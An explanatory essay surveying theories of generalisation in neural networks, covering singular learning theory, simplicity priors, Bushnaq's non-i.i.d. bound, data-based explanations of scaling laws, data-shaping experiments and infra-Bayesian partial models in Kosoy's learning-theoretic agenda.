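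A smaller model supports his general point better. In f(x) = θ1³ + θ2x, the function x has λ = 2/3 and the constant 1 has λ = 1, because cubing θ1 makes the loss very flat around θ1 = 0. Murfet accepted the general point without needing an example. He said that Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to specify a machine from scratch, whereas λ measures the information needed to refine parameters that are already almost right. A designer can make that second amount small even for a complicated function.

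Murfet then separated two puzzles. The first is how overparameterised models can generalise at all when classical versions of Occam's razor penalise every parameter. He thought singular learning theory came close to solving this, though he listed several gaps, including the reliance on infinite data and the difference between Bayesian learning and SGD. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. He thought the theory was far from explaining this, because an explanation must involve something specific to networks and some account of what makes data natural. In his view, the theory does reduce the second puzzle to why L0, λ and ν are low for networks on such data.

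Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. He agreed that the reduction was not trivial, but did not find the other puzzle very mysterious, since an ideal Bayesian should give some probability to every computable model. Murfet had met people who believed that the theory had solved the puzzle about natural data, and he said Skalse's complaint about how advocates presented the theory was fair. Skalse accepted that his polynomial was pathological and that in real networks a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity. Both expected the theory to help explain abrupt changes during training.

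They still disagreed about how well Bayesian theory describes real training. Skalse, relying on his work with Mingard, thought the gap was small, while Murfet thought it was probably larger. In the AXRP interview, Murfet said that SGD had behaved as the Bayesian theory predicts in one toy model, but that the general relation between the two was very unclear. There is also disagreement about applying an infinite-data theory to finite data. Murfet had found its formulas surprisingly accurate in small experiments, but *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that for high-dimensional networks the errors could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters.

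In Skalse's own explanation, training is likely to find a simple function that fits the data because of the bias of the parameter-function map and the similarity between SGD and random drawing. When a reader asked why a simple function should have a low test error, Skalse answered that he was assuming that real problems follow something like Solomonoff's prior, with simple sources more common than complex ones. He said that mathematics cannot establish this assumption about the real world. His theory therefore needs an assumption about data just as much as singular learning theory does, but he states it openly.

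Another reader proposed a way to connect λ to the data. If a network with three hidden units generates the labels and the learner has four, the spare unit lets the learner vary its parameters more while staying close to the correct answer, so λ is lower than it would be for labels from a four-unit network. Skalse asked whether this simply assumed that the bias of networks matches the world. The reader answered that it assumed only that small networks are good models of how real data arise. Skalse considered these nearly the same assumption, but the reader's version is easier to use because a researcher can generate data from small networks and test the prediction about λ.

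### Simple by which measure?

Several readers objected that Kolmogorov complexity is the wrong measure for networks. One argued that it has little to do with how a network learns. Another wrote that singular learning theory is the better theory if networks find functions with low λ instead of functions with short programs. Skalse conceded that he had used the term loosely and that nobody knew exactly which kind of complexity networks minimise. He guessed that fully connected networks minimise something close to the size of the smallest Boolean circuit that computes the function. He still wanted to keep some connection to computation, because he thought that human judgements about which answers are plausible mostly follow it.

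A further comment in the thread shows why the usual argument from Kolmogorov complexity explains less than it seems to. A general theorem about programs implies that P(f) is at most about 2^(−K(f)) for any parameter-function map with a short description, and this applies to polynomials as much as to networks. So no simple map can give much probability to any particular complex function. But a simple map can still give almost no probability to many simple functions, and the theorem does not explain why this happens to fewer simple functions with networks than with polynomials.

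Networks can treat a function as complex even when a very short program computes it. One such function is the parity of seven bits (whether the number of ones is odd). Mingard studied a simplified network for which the natural measure of complexity is the length of the shortest formula that joins combinations of conditions with "or", such as "the message comes from a stranger and contains a link, or it requests payment". Seven-bit parity requires 64 separate combinations, the most that any function of seven bits needs, so a learner that favours short formulas of this kind will treat it as complex.

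Vaintrob makes a related objection in the discussion with Bushnaq and Hänni. Gradient descent can reach a solution only if a path of gradual improvements leads there. No such path leads to the most compact solution to the parity problem, so training either fails or reaches a less compact one. Bushnaq agreed and called his slides an oversimplified story. The objection also counts against treating SGD as random drawing in general, because random drawing does not depend on whether a path exists.

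Preferring simple solutions may also be a mistake. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a problem that took evolution millions of years to solve is probably a shortcut, which works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from other sources. It recommends using a small network to detect such shortcuts. At the first office, a bias towards rules with few conditions would choose the payment rule over the stranger-and-link rule, and the filter would catch the fraudulent invoice. But if all the old spam had carried the same footer, a rule about the footer would have been just as short, and it would have stopped working once the spammers removed the footer.

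### A bound without i.i.d. inputs

The theorems of singular learning theory cover only new examples from the training distribution, so they do not apply to the invoice either. Bushnaq, then at the interpretability company Goodfire, derived a bound in *From SLT to AIT* (2025) that does not require i.i.d. inputs.

The inputs x1, …, xn can be arbitrary. A fixed program μ takes each input and gives the probability that its label is "yes". The learner starts with equal weight on every parameter setting in a bounded region, updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each label, and predicts with the weighted average of the networks' predictions. Its loss on a label is −log₂ of the probability it gave that label.

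To apply the theorem, choose any parameter setting w* as a reference and any tolerance ε. Consider all the settings whose log-probabilities stay within ε bits of the reference network's on every possible input. If they make up a fraction 2^(−C) of the region, C is the cost in bits of specifying the reference network to that precision. Then

expected total loss ≤ H + D + C + nε,

where H is the total loss of a predictor that knows μ, and D is the extra loss of the reference network on the inputs that arrive. The proof uses the same step as Solomonoff's. The close settings start with a share 2^(−C) of the weight, and each gives the observed labels at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that the reference network gives them.

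Suppose 1,000 parameters must each be right to ten bits and the others do not matter, so that C is 10,000, and let ε be 0.001. Over a million labels, the learner loses at most 11,000 bits more than the reference network, or 0.011 bits per label. Over 10,000 labels, the bound is 10,010 bits, which is vacuous because guessing loses only one bit per label, or 10,000 bits in total.

Instead of i.i.d. sampling, Bushnaq requires a reference network that predicts well on whatever inputs arrive. If a classifier of animal photographs is given only outdoor scenes at first and indoor scenes later, the reference network must work on both. The networks near it must also agree with it on every input that might occur, whereas singular learning theory requires agreement only on average over the training distribution. The rule that labels the inputs must also stay the same. Ruling out certain inputs in advance,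 such as extremely bright images, may make C smaller.

The theorem does not prove that any real problem has a good reference network with a small C. Bushnaq first derives a similar bound for programs with limited time and memory, where he says that efficient predictors seem to exist for many real problems but he does not know why. This is the simplicity assumption with a limit on computation added.

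The bound also does not guarantee good predictions immediately after a change. It limits the total loss, and the learner may incur most of that loss on the new inputs. If each confident mistake adds ten bits to the loss, a bound of 11,000 bits allows 1,100 such mistakes, all of which could be on messages from hijacked accounts. The bound applies only if the learner keeps receiving correct labels and updating on them, so it does not cover a network that developers train on outdoor photographs, freeze and then use indoors.

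The connection to Solomonoff induction is partly conjecture. Bushnaq expects that a universal computer with enough time and memory can predict almost as well as any network, with an added penalty for describing the network's architecture. The converse, that a Bayesian learner on networks can do almost as well as one on programs, is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since his definition of a network is broad enough to include polynomials. He tried to prove the converse for transformers that write out intermediate steps, but could not give the unused parameters enough freedom to vary without disturbing the computation.

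The theorem concerns Bayesian averaging over all parameter settings, and nobody trains large networks that way. To apply it to gradient descent, someone would have to show that gradient descent and Bayesian averaging give similar predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The experiments in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* do not settle this, because their test inputs came from the same data sets as the training examples. Estimating C for a real network is another of Bushnaq's open problems, and until someone solves it, nobody can calculate the bound for any network in use.

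## Explicit models of the structure in real data

Simplicity is a very general assumption, and it is hard to derive numbers from it for a large network. Other theories assume something more specific about data and make predictions that researchers can test. Most of these predictions concern *neural scaling laws*. As developers add parameters or training data, a network's loss falls along a regular curve. For a network with N parameters, it has roughly the form

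L(N) = E + A · N^(−α),

where E is the loss that remains however large the network gets, because the data are partly unpredictable. Each doubling of N multiplies the excess over E by 2^(−α). Developers usually find the exponent α by training networks of several sizes and fitting the curve. A theory of data would predict it in advance.

### Data near a low-dimensional surface

The cropped CIFAR-10 images are points in a space of 2,352 dimensions, but photographs fill very little of that space. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) assumes that a trained network maps its inputs onto a surface, or *manifold*, of much smaller dimension d, and that the correct output changes smoothly along this surface. The loss then depends on how finely the network can divide the surface.

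1. Treat the surface as a d-dimensional cube and cut it into N small cubes, about one per parameter. Each has sides of length s = N^(−1/d).
2. Approximate the correct output within each small cube by a linear function. If the output varies smoothly, the error is proportional to s².
3. Square the error to get the loss, which is therefore proportional to s⁴, or N^(−4/d).

The second step uses linear functions because ReLU networks compute functions made up of linear pieces. With d = 20, doubling N cuts the loss by about 13 per cent, and halving the loss takes 32 times as many parameters. With d = 5, doubling N cuts the loss by 43 per cent. The loss can fall faster if the correct output has some further simple structure, so the theory predicts only that α is at least 4/d.

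Sharma and Kaplan measured d independently, because the theory could not be tested if d could only be inferred from α. They estimated it from the distances between the activations that different inputs produce in a network's last hidden layer. This works because, in d dimensions, the chance that a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as its nearest is 2^(−d). That chance is one in four on a flat sheet (d = 2) and about one in a million for d = 20.

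The prediction fitted artificial data well. When random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs supplied the correct outputs, 4/α for the networks that learned from them was close to the measured d. In a more demanding test, the correct output was the sum of the outputs of two teachers, one with three inputs and one with six. A network can learn the two parts separately, so the theory predicts that only the larger part's dimension matters, and the measured exponent matched this prediction. The prediction also fitted small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 quite well, although overfitting made α hard to measure.

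The result is much less informative for language. Earlier work had found an α of about 0.076, which corresponds to 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in GPT-2. These values satisfy the inequality, but α is well above 4/d, and the measurement method is unreliable above about 20 dimensions. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, it gave about 7 dimensions, so one number may not describe the surface at every scale.

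The smoothness part of the assumption concerns labels. Random labels change abruptly from one photograph to the next, so the theory does not predict the same improvement for them. But d describes the activations of a trained network, so the assumption is hard to check before training. The derivation also assumes unlimited data. It describes how closely a network of a given size can approximate the right answer, but not how many examples the network needs.

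### Data built from parts

A smooth function on a surface can still be far too hard to learn from limited data. ImageNet has an estimated dimension of about 50, and in 50 dimensions, halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes about a quadrillion times as many examples. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini et al., 2023) assumes instead that data have a hierarchy. For example, a picture might contain a face, which contains eyes, which contain edges. The paper's *random hierarchy model* generates artificial classification tasks with this structure.

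1. Start with one of n_c class labels.
2. Replace the label with a string of s symbols, chosen at random from the m strings that the rules allow for it.
3. Replace each symbol in the same way with a string of lower-level symbols, and continue until there have been L rounds of replacement.

Each task has its own rules, which are drawn at random and then kept fixed. The m strings that can replace the same symbol are *synonyms*, and no string can replace two different symbols. The learner sees only the bottom row and has to work out the label.

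Suppose there are ten labels, ten symbols at each level and ten synonyms for each symbol, every string is a pair, and L is 3. The bottom row then has eight symbols, and each of the 100 million possible rows has exactly one label. The inputs themselves have no structure in this case, so all the structure is in how the labels relate to them, as the random-label argument requires.

A learner can discover synonyms by counting how often each pair appears at a given position in each class. Synonyms have the same true frequencies, while other pairs usually differ. If there are v symbols at each level, the relative size of these differences is about 1/√(m^L/(mv)). With P training examples, a particular pair turns up about P/(n_c·m·v) times in a given position and class, so the relative sampling noise is about 1 divided by the square root of that number. The noise drops to the size of the differences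 when

P = n_c · m^L.

In the example, this comes to 10,000 of the 100 million rows. A fourth level would raise the requirement to only 100,000 rows, out of 10 quadrillion. Once the learner knows the synonyms, it can replace each pair with its parent symbol, which halves the length of the row, and then repeat the process.

Deep convolutional networks needed close to this number of examples. At about the same point, swapping synonyms no longer changed their internal activations. Two-layer networks needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. Depth alone was not enough, since deep networks failed in a training regime that prevents them from learning new features.

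Cagnetta and colleagues then changed the rules so that every pair was equally common in every class. Deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90 per cent of all inputs. The new tables of rules are no longer than the old ones, so program length cannot explain why one task is learnable and the other is not. The networks evidently need correlations between the label and small parts of the input. Parity, a special case of the altered task, has no such correlations.

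There is little evidence from real images. With ten classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, the formula gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples for CIFAR-10, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But the numbers of levels and synonyms are plausible guesses rather than measurements of photographs, and a fourth level would raise the upper figure to about 500,000.

### Many skills, some of them rare

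Predicting text takes many abilities, such as continuing a sequence of numbers or recalling a fact. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that these abilities come in separate units, or *quanta*, each of which a network has either learned or not. It also assumes that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and that the k-th most frequently used is useful in a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

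Once a network has learned the first n skills, its excess loss comes from the remaining skills, whose total share is proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). Adding data helps less, because a rare skill has to appear often enough in the training set to be learned. With D examples, the number of learned skills grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). For α = 0.4, doubling the parameters cuts the excess loss by 24 per cent, and doubling the data cuts it by 18 per cent.

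Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism by training networks on a mix of 500 parity problems whose frequencies followed the assumed law. The networks learned each problem rather abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly. The exponent for training steps was about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, because the rarer problems took less extra time than the theory assumes. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds more generally that the theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

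Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 predictions by a small language model on real text, grouped those that would push the weights in similar directions during training, and treated each group as a skill. From the scaling of the Pythia models, they expected the group sizes to fall with rank at a slope of −1.08 on logarithmic axes. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This match is weak evidence, because the same method gave about −1.1 on the parity problems, where the true slope was −1.4.

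Even the expected slope is doubtful. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) point out in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that the fit behind it left out the unavoidable loss E, and that including E nearly doubles the exponent. Michaud and colleagues consider their assumption that skills are separate to be their riskiest. Loss on most tokens falls gradually over several model sizes, which they can explain only by supposing that most predictions draw on many skills.

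A distinction that matters in only one prediction in a million hardly affects the average loss. If the theory is right, a network will therefore learn it late or not at all, however much people care about it, which is a concern for safety.

### Exponents from the statistics of language

A better test would measure a property of the text and use it to predict the exponent without adjustable parameters. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) does this for the amount of training data, using two statistics. The first is the correlation between two tokens, which weakens with the distance n between them roughly as n^(−β). The second is the uncertainty about the next token given the n tokens before it. This uncertainty falls toward a minimum as n grows, and its excess over that minimum is roughly proportional to n^(−γ).

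As in the hierarchy model, the derivation compares a signal with sampling noise. With P training tokens, the noise in a measured correlation is about P^(−1/2). A correlation at distance n stands out only if n^(−β) is larger than this, so the longest useful context grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the network quickly learns to use everything within that distance, most of its excess loss comes from the text beyond it, and

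excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

The researchers measured both statistics in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent | Cut in excess loss when the text doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 | 12% |
| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 9% |

Transformers that the researchers trained from scratch followed the predicted slopes closely. The theory also predicts how the learning curves for different context lengths relate, and the curves nearly coincided after rescaling by the two statistics. This is much stronger evidence than the older theories had for language, because the researchers did not use the slopes of the learning curves to set β or γ.

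Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models because long contexts are too varied to count, but several architectures gave consistent values. The useful contexts in their tests reached only a few tens of tokens, while the largest models accept more than 100,000. The researchers also expect the formula to fail for shallow networks, which would learn too slowly within the available context. The exponent therefore also depends on the learner, although the formula contains only properties of the text.

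Two other recent papers start from Zipf's law, by which a few words are very common and most are rare. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling laws from it by adding assumptions about how vocabulary and entropy grow with the length of a text. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) calculates how the loss depends on a network's width in a simplified model that predicts each token from the one before. The calculated curves closely match experiments on two collections of text.

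Other researchers doubt that the exponents come from power laws in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on random walks between about 8,000 randomly connected points. These data contain no power laws, but the loss still followed a power law. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that general features of language models fix the exponents, while the data mainly change the coefficients. In their formula, one part of the loss is inversely proportional to the network's width, another to its depth, and a third to the cube root of training time. The formula fits the published losses of DeepMind's Chinchilla language models quite well.

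A fixed exponent of one third is hard to reconcile with 0.185 and 0.141, but the two theories may describe different situations. Cagnetta and colleagues study networks trained on limited text, whereas Liu and Gore assume a steady supply of new text and a limited number of training steps. Experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues give some support to both theories. As the training text became more like natural language, the exponent for model size fell from about 0.98 to 0.5, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. According to the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), theory only partly explains why exponents seem to depend more on data than on architecture.

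### The alignment argument

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment researchers should study how data shape a network. Fine-tuning a model on examples of good behaviour, training it on human preferences and having it follow a written constitution all influence behaviour indirectly, by changing the distribution the model effectively learns from. The data determine which parameter settings have a low loss, training finds one of those settings, and the resulting internal structure determines what the system does on new inputs. Developers who rely on this process without understanding its intermediate steps have little basis for confidence in the outcome.

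The paper also argues that training data may not be enough to teach a model the right behaviour, even if they fully specify it. A description of human values could run to thousands of pages of rules and exceptions, and a much simpler shortcut might comply with most of them. A Bayesian learner trades loss against the learning coefficient, so it can prefer the shortcut until it has seen enough examples. If developers stopped training before then, the model would have learned the shortcut instead of the full set of rules.

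This shows only that the failure is possible, and doesn't establish that it is likely. In the experiment the paper cites as support, small transformers did approach a simpler solution before settling on one with lower loss, but the simpler solution generalised and the later one memorised. Whether a preference for simplicity helps or harms alignment depends on which solution is simpler.

Like Hoogland, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw a comparison to steam engines. They use it to answer the objection that trial and error has worked well so far. The comparison is reasonable, but it does not establish that alignment needs this particular kind of theory. They also concede that the understanding needed for safety may be unattainable. Reinforcement learning makes this understanding harder to get, because an agent's actions change the data it learns from.

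The theories of data described so far mostly predict average loss, so they supply only a small part of this understanding. We could not use a curve of average loss on the first office's old messages to distinguish the stranger-and-link rule from the payment rule. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes the question of what determines scaling exponents and names the manifold and skill-frequency theories as possible answers. It treats behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as a separate problem, which depends on inductive bias rather than training loss.

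### Using data to choose between two rules

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained small transformers to judge whether a row of brackets is correctly nested. They left out of the training data every row that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as one that begins with a closing bracket. A network could then fit all the training data either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts. Testing a network on the omitted rows shows which rule it learned, because only the counting rule accepts them.

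When two solutions have equal loss, a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet therefore measured how each solution's coefficient would change if a given training example had more weight. They looked for examples that raised one coefficient much more than the other, generated more examples of the same kind, and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

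With the original data, the networks' average accuracy on the omitted rows was 31 per cent, and most networks learned the counting rule. One new data set added rows that were correctly nested except for two surplus closing brackets at the end. Based on the measurements, these rows would make the nesting rule harder to learn. All 100 networks learned the counting rule, and average accuracy on the omitted rows fell to 0.4 per cent. The other data set added rows with almost equal counts, which should have made the counting rule harder to learn. Average accuracy rose to 50 per cent.

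Both rules reject all the added rows, so these examples give a network no direct evidence of which rule is right. The result is an advance on predicting average loss because Wang and Murfet used the relation between data and learning to change how networks behave on inputs absent from training.

The theory's predictions were partly wrong. The rows with almost equal counts were meant to raise the learning coefficient of the counting rule, but they lowered the coefficients of both rules, and lowered the nesting rule's more. The networks moved in the intended direction, but not for the predicted reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for the method, which assumes very small changes. The method also assumes that ordinary training favours the same solutions as a Bayesian learner, which is still a hypothesis.

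They also tried the approach on a language model with three million parameters, targeting a circuit that continues a phrase by copying what followed the same words earlier in the text. Ignoring the tokens most closely associated with such repetition almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, and giving them two or four times the usual weight made it form sooner.

Applying this to alignment would be much harder. Wang and Murfet knew both rules in advance and had trained networks that followed each one. They could tell which rule a network followed by testing it on the omitted rows. An office in that position could add some labelled messages from hijacked accounts to its training data. The method would be more valuable where people cannot produce or judge the cases on which two solutions disagree, but there it would also be difficult to find a network known to have the right solution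 and measure its learning coefficient.

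## Infra-Bayesianism and the assumption of a partial model

The theories of data described so far concern a learner that receives examples and makes predictions. An agent also acts, and its actions change what it sees next, so a model of text or photographs covers only part of what determines its success. Infra-Bayesianism, which Demski recommended to Shah, is a theory of agents. It assumes that an agent can describe some features of its world correctly, and is used to study how much reward the agent can secure with that description alone.

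### The learning-theoretic agenda

Infra-Bayesianism is part of a wider programme that Vanessa Kosoy first described in 2018 and updated in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The programme's goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which researchers could use to prove that a particular design is aligned. They would still have to become confident in the model's assumptions, but Kosoy considers this much better than relying on a series of informal steps, each of which may be wrong or hide an assumption. Kosoy draws a comparison with computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses a birthday as a password. Checking that the assumptions hold in the real system may require physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology.

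The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI gives every computable environment a weight from Solomonoff's prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning no agent does better on average over that prior. Kosoy wants a guarantee for each environment separately.

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 99.9 per cent to one world and 0.1 per cent to another. Without a test to reveal which world it is in, it will earn 1,000 units of reward in the first and nothing in the second. The test uses up 10 units and adds only about 1 on average, so a Bayes-optimal agent skips it. If the agent is in the second world, it earns nothing, even though skipping the test gave the highest average reward over both worlds. Kosoy argues that we live in only one universe, and that success on average over imagined ones gives no clear reason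 to expect success here. A guarantee for each environment also shows how much data an agent needs, which matters if it has to learn human values in a practical amount of time.

The usual guarantee of this kind for agents is a regret bound, and most of these bounds assume that the problem is realisable. Kosoy thinks this assumption fails for any agent in the real world.

### Why a full model is out of reach

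To learn from a hypothesis, a Bayesian agent normally has to compute what it predicts, so each hypothesis must require less computation than the agent itself. But the world contains the agent's own hardware, along with other people and programs, and an exact model of all this would need more computation than the agent has. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) calls this problem *irreflexivity*. It also arises between agents of similar ability. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, neither simulation ever finishes.

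The nearest available hypothesis is sometimes good enough, but Gelb gives an example in which it never is. A learner assumes it is watching independent flips of a biased coin, and estimates the chance of heads from the share of heads so far. The sequence is in fact one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about two-thirds to the side that will not appear in the next run. If it bets on the side it considers likelier, it is wrong for about the first third of every run. Over the first 20 runs, which take about a million flips, it makes roughly 350,000 mistakes. Someone who always bet on the previous outcome would make at most 20. More data does not help, because the runs keep getting longer.

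A larger hypothesis class could include this sequence, but any class that an agent can feasibly search will leave out other patterns. One reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner need not be able to run its hypotheses. In the reader's example, an unknown function assigns a number to every network of points. The number is the size of either the largest group of points that are all connected to one another or the largest group with no connections at all. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks. Yet a learner that can choose its own example can tell them apart by asking about n points that are all connected, since the answer is n in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply in the thread was that such cases exist but are contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that a class people can specify and an agent can feasibly learn would contain an exact description of the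 universe. That seems right, though it is a judgement about the classes people might use and not a theorem.

### Credal sets and guaranteed reward

Infra-Bayesianism therefore replaces the complete description with a partial model. A partial model M assigns to every action a *credal set* M(a), a closed convex set of probability distributions over what the agent may observe. A convex set contains every mixture of any two of its distributions. The model is true if the actual distribution lies in the set in every round. Within the set, the environment may change from round to round, react to the agent's earlier actions or work against the agent.

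The first office could use a partial model of its mail. The office might assume only that at least 95 per cent of messages that press for payment are fraudulent, whoever sends them, and assume nothing about who writes to it or how often. This model could stay true after a thief took over a colleague's account, whereas a full model of the old mail would become false.

The guaranteed value of an action is the lowest expected reward that its credal set allows. The best guaranteed value of any action is

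V = max over actions a of [ min over P in M(a) of the expected reward under P ].

Suppose that action A has a mean reward between 0.6 and 0.9, action B has one between 0.2 and 1.0, and both means can vary within their ranges. The lowest possible mean is 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, so V is 0.6 and the rule selects A. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent's expected total reward is at least 600, however the means vary. If B's mean were 1.0 throughout, the agent's expected total would be up to 400 lower than if it had always chosen B.

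A Bayesian agent has to choose a prior over the values in each range. If it treats all values as equally likely, A is worth 0.75 on average and B 0.6, so it also chooses A. But if B's range were 0.55 to 1.0, B's average would be 0.775 and the Bayesian would choose B. The worst-case rule would still choose A, because A's minimum would be 0.05 higher than B's.

Regret in this theory compares the agent with V:

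regret(T) = T × V − expected total reward over T rounds.

This is an easier standard than the one for Hedge, which is the best fixed option in hindsight. An agent that always chooses A has no regret here, even if B would have given a higher reward in every round.

Gelb uses a bet to show why an agent might want this kind of caution. Omega, a very good predictor, can ask Bob one of two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance that the answer is yes. Bob wins $1.10 if he answers correctly and loses $1 if he does not. He assumes that his answer does not influence the truth, so each bet looks favourable to him. But Omega can foresee his answers and will ask a question that he gets wrong, if there is one. Bob would answer both correctly only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents per round. An infra-Bayesian agent, Ingrid, allows for every way Omega might choose the question.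 She finds that any fixed pair of answers has a negative guaranteed value, and refuses to bet. If she had a coin that Omega could not predict, she could flip it to choose her answer and earn an average of 5 cents per round.

Infra-Bayesianism also needs a rule for learning from observations, and simply conditioning each distribution in a credal set can make an agent abandon a good plan. For example, suppose a fair coin is flipped and the agent is in one of two possible worlds, P or Q. If the coin lands tails, the agent receives 0 in P and 1 in Q. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between a safe option worth 0.5 and a risky option worth 1 in P and 0 in Q. Before the flip, planning to take the risky option is worth 0.5 in either world, while planning to take the safe option is worth only 0.25 in P, so the risky plan has the better worst case. After heads, the risky option has a worst case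 of 0, so the agent would switch to the safe option.

The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by storing each distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b, and valuing a reward function f at

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

When the coin lands heads, the update moves the value of the tails branch into b. In the example, this adds 0.5 to b in Q and nothing in P. The risky option is still worth 0.5 in both worlds, and the safe option is worth 0.25 in P, so the agent keeps to its plan.

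### Does every world have a partial model?

In the exchange with Shah, Demski presented infra-Bayesianism as a response to the unrealistic assumptions of Solomonoff induction. Infra-Bayesianism assumes that useful partial models exist. This assumption is weaker than the usual one, which may be why Shah had not recognised it as an assumption, but Demski maintained that not every world satisfies it.

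Shah asked why not, suggesting that every world might have some partial model. None of the theory's technical results seemed to him to depend on the model being useful. Demski first gave a no-free-lunch answer: there could be a world where, whatever an infra-Bayesian agent expects, the opposite happens. He thought this showed that the theory assumes something, but he did not find it very compelling.

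His second answer was that people and neural networks predict a great deal with models far smaller and faster than the universe, because simple low-level rules often produce simple behaviour at a higher level. We might have lived in a world where predicting anything well required modelling the lowest level in full. Demski admitted that such a world might be logically impossible, since it is hard to imagine one that contains computers but lacks simple higher-level patterns. He also guessed that worlds drawn from an infra-Bayesian prior would resemble ours more than worlds drawn from Solomonoff's prior, though he said he did not know how to draw a world from an infra-Bayesian prior.

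The definition of V gives the clearest answer to Shah. The model that permits every distribution after every action is true in every world, including Demski's contrary one. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, its V is 0, which any agent achieves. So some partial model is always true, and the theorems hold even when no useful model exists. They guarantee something useful only if the agent's class contains a true partial model with a V well above the minimum. Demski made the same point when he wrote that if believing some true partial model would lead the agent to a non-trivial reward, the agent will eventually do at least that well.

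Shah accepted the assumption as reasonable and restated it as the claim that some partial model describes the world well enough to give a non-vacuous regret bound.

The assumption also distinguishes real labels from random ones, as any explanation of generalisation must. If the digit images have random labels, each guess is right only 10 per cent of the time, and every true model must allow for this, so V cannot exceed 0.1. With the real labels, a true partial model could guarantee much more. But Shah's wording of the assumption is close to assuming that the theory works in our world. Researchers can check the assumption only once a theorist names a particular class of partial models. Demski conceded that it also does not explain which regularities neural networks exploit, although he thought it plausible that they succeed for related reasons.

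### Learning which partial model is true

An agent that does not know the ranges for A and B has to learn what each action guarantees. With two actions, an old method, EXP3, is enough. By the bound given earlier, its regret after 10,000 rounds is at most about 167 compared with always choosing A. Always choosing A would earn at least 6,000 on average, so EXP3 earns more than 5,800 on average without knowing the ranges. But the bound grows with the number of actions, and it was already vacuous with 1,000. With very many actions, an agent needs a model that relates the actions to one another.

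In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025, first released in 2024), Kosoy proved the first such bound for a class with infinitely many actions. In a *bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly picks an action and sees only the result of that action. In one example, an algorithm sets the traffic lights at two junctions. Residents drive to the beach through one junction or to the cinema through the other, and a third road crosses both routes. The model assumes that the average number of trips on the third road and the average total of beach and cinema trips are both constant, but the algorithm has to learn their values. The model does not specify how residents split between beach and cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves.

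Ordinary bandit theory does not cover this case. The split can change unpredictably, so no fixed distribution describes the traffic, and a small change to the lights could alter the split abruptly. Kosoy's algorithm still has a regret of about √T, up to logarithmic factors. Regret is measured against the lowest waiting time that fixed settings can guarantee under the worst permitted split. Favouring the beach road does not lower this guaranteed time, because in the worst case everyone goes to the cinema.

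The theorem applies only if each hypothesis restricts just the average outcome, and does so through equations rather than inequalities. The reward must also be a convex function of the outcome that does not change too steeply. Kosoy warns that regret bounds are often poor when the reward is the only feedback and each hypothesis is an inequality, such as "this action gives a reward of at least 0.6". The ranges for A and B are inequalities of this kind, so the theorem does not cover the simplest illustration of a partial model.

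*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives a more general theory that allows any partial models. It identifies a quantity that determines whether an agent can learn a class with regret that grows more slowly than T. It also gives an algorithm that learns from an imaginary betting market, in which each model in the class is a bettor and the odds are the agent's current prediction. The algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A true model's bettor would profit if the odds kept contradicting the model, but it can never own more than all the money in the market, so the odds cannot contradict a true model for long.

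Predictions that agree with a true model are not enough for good decisions, though. Suppose the model implies that an action's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the model but too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

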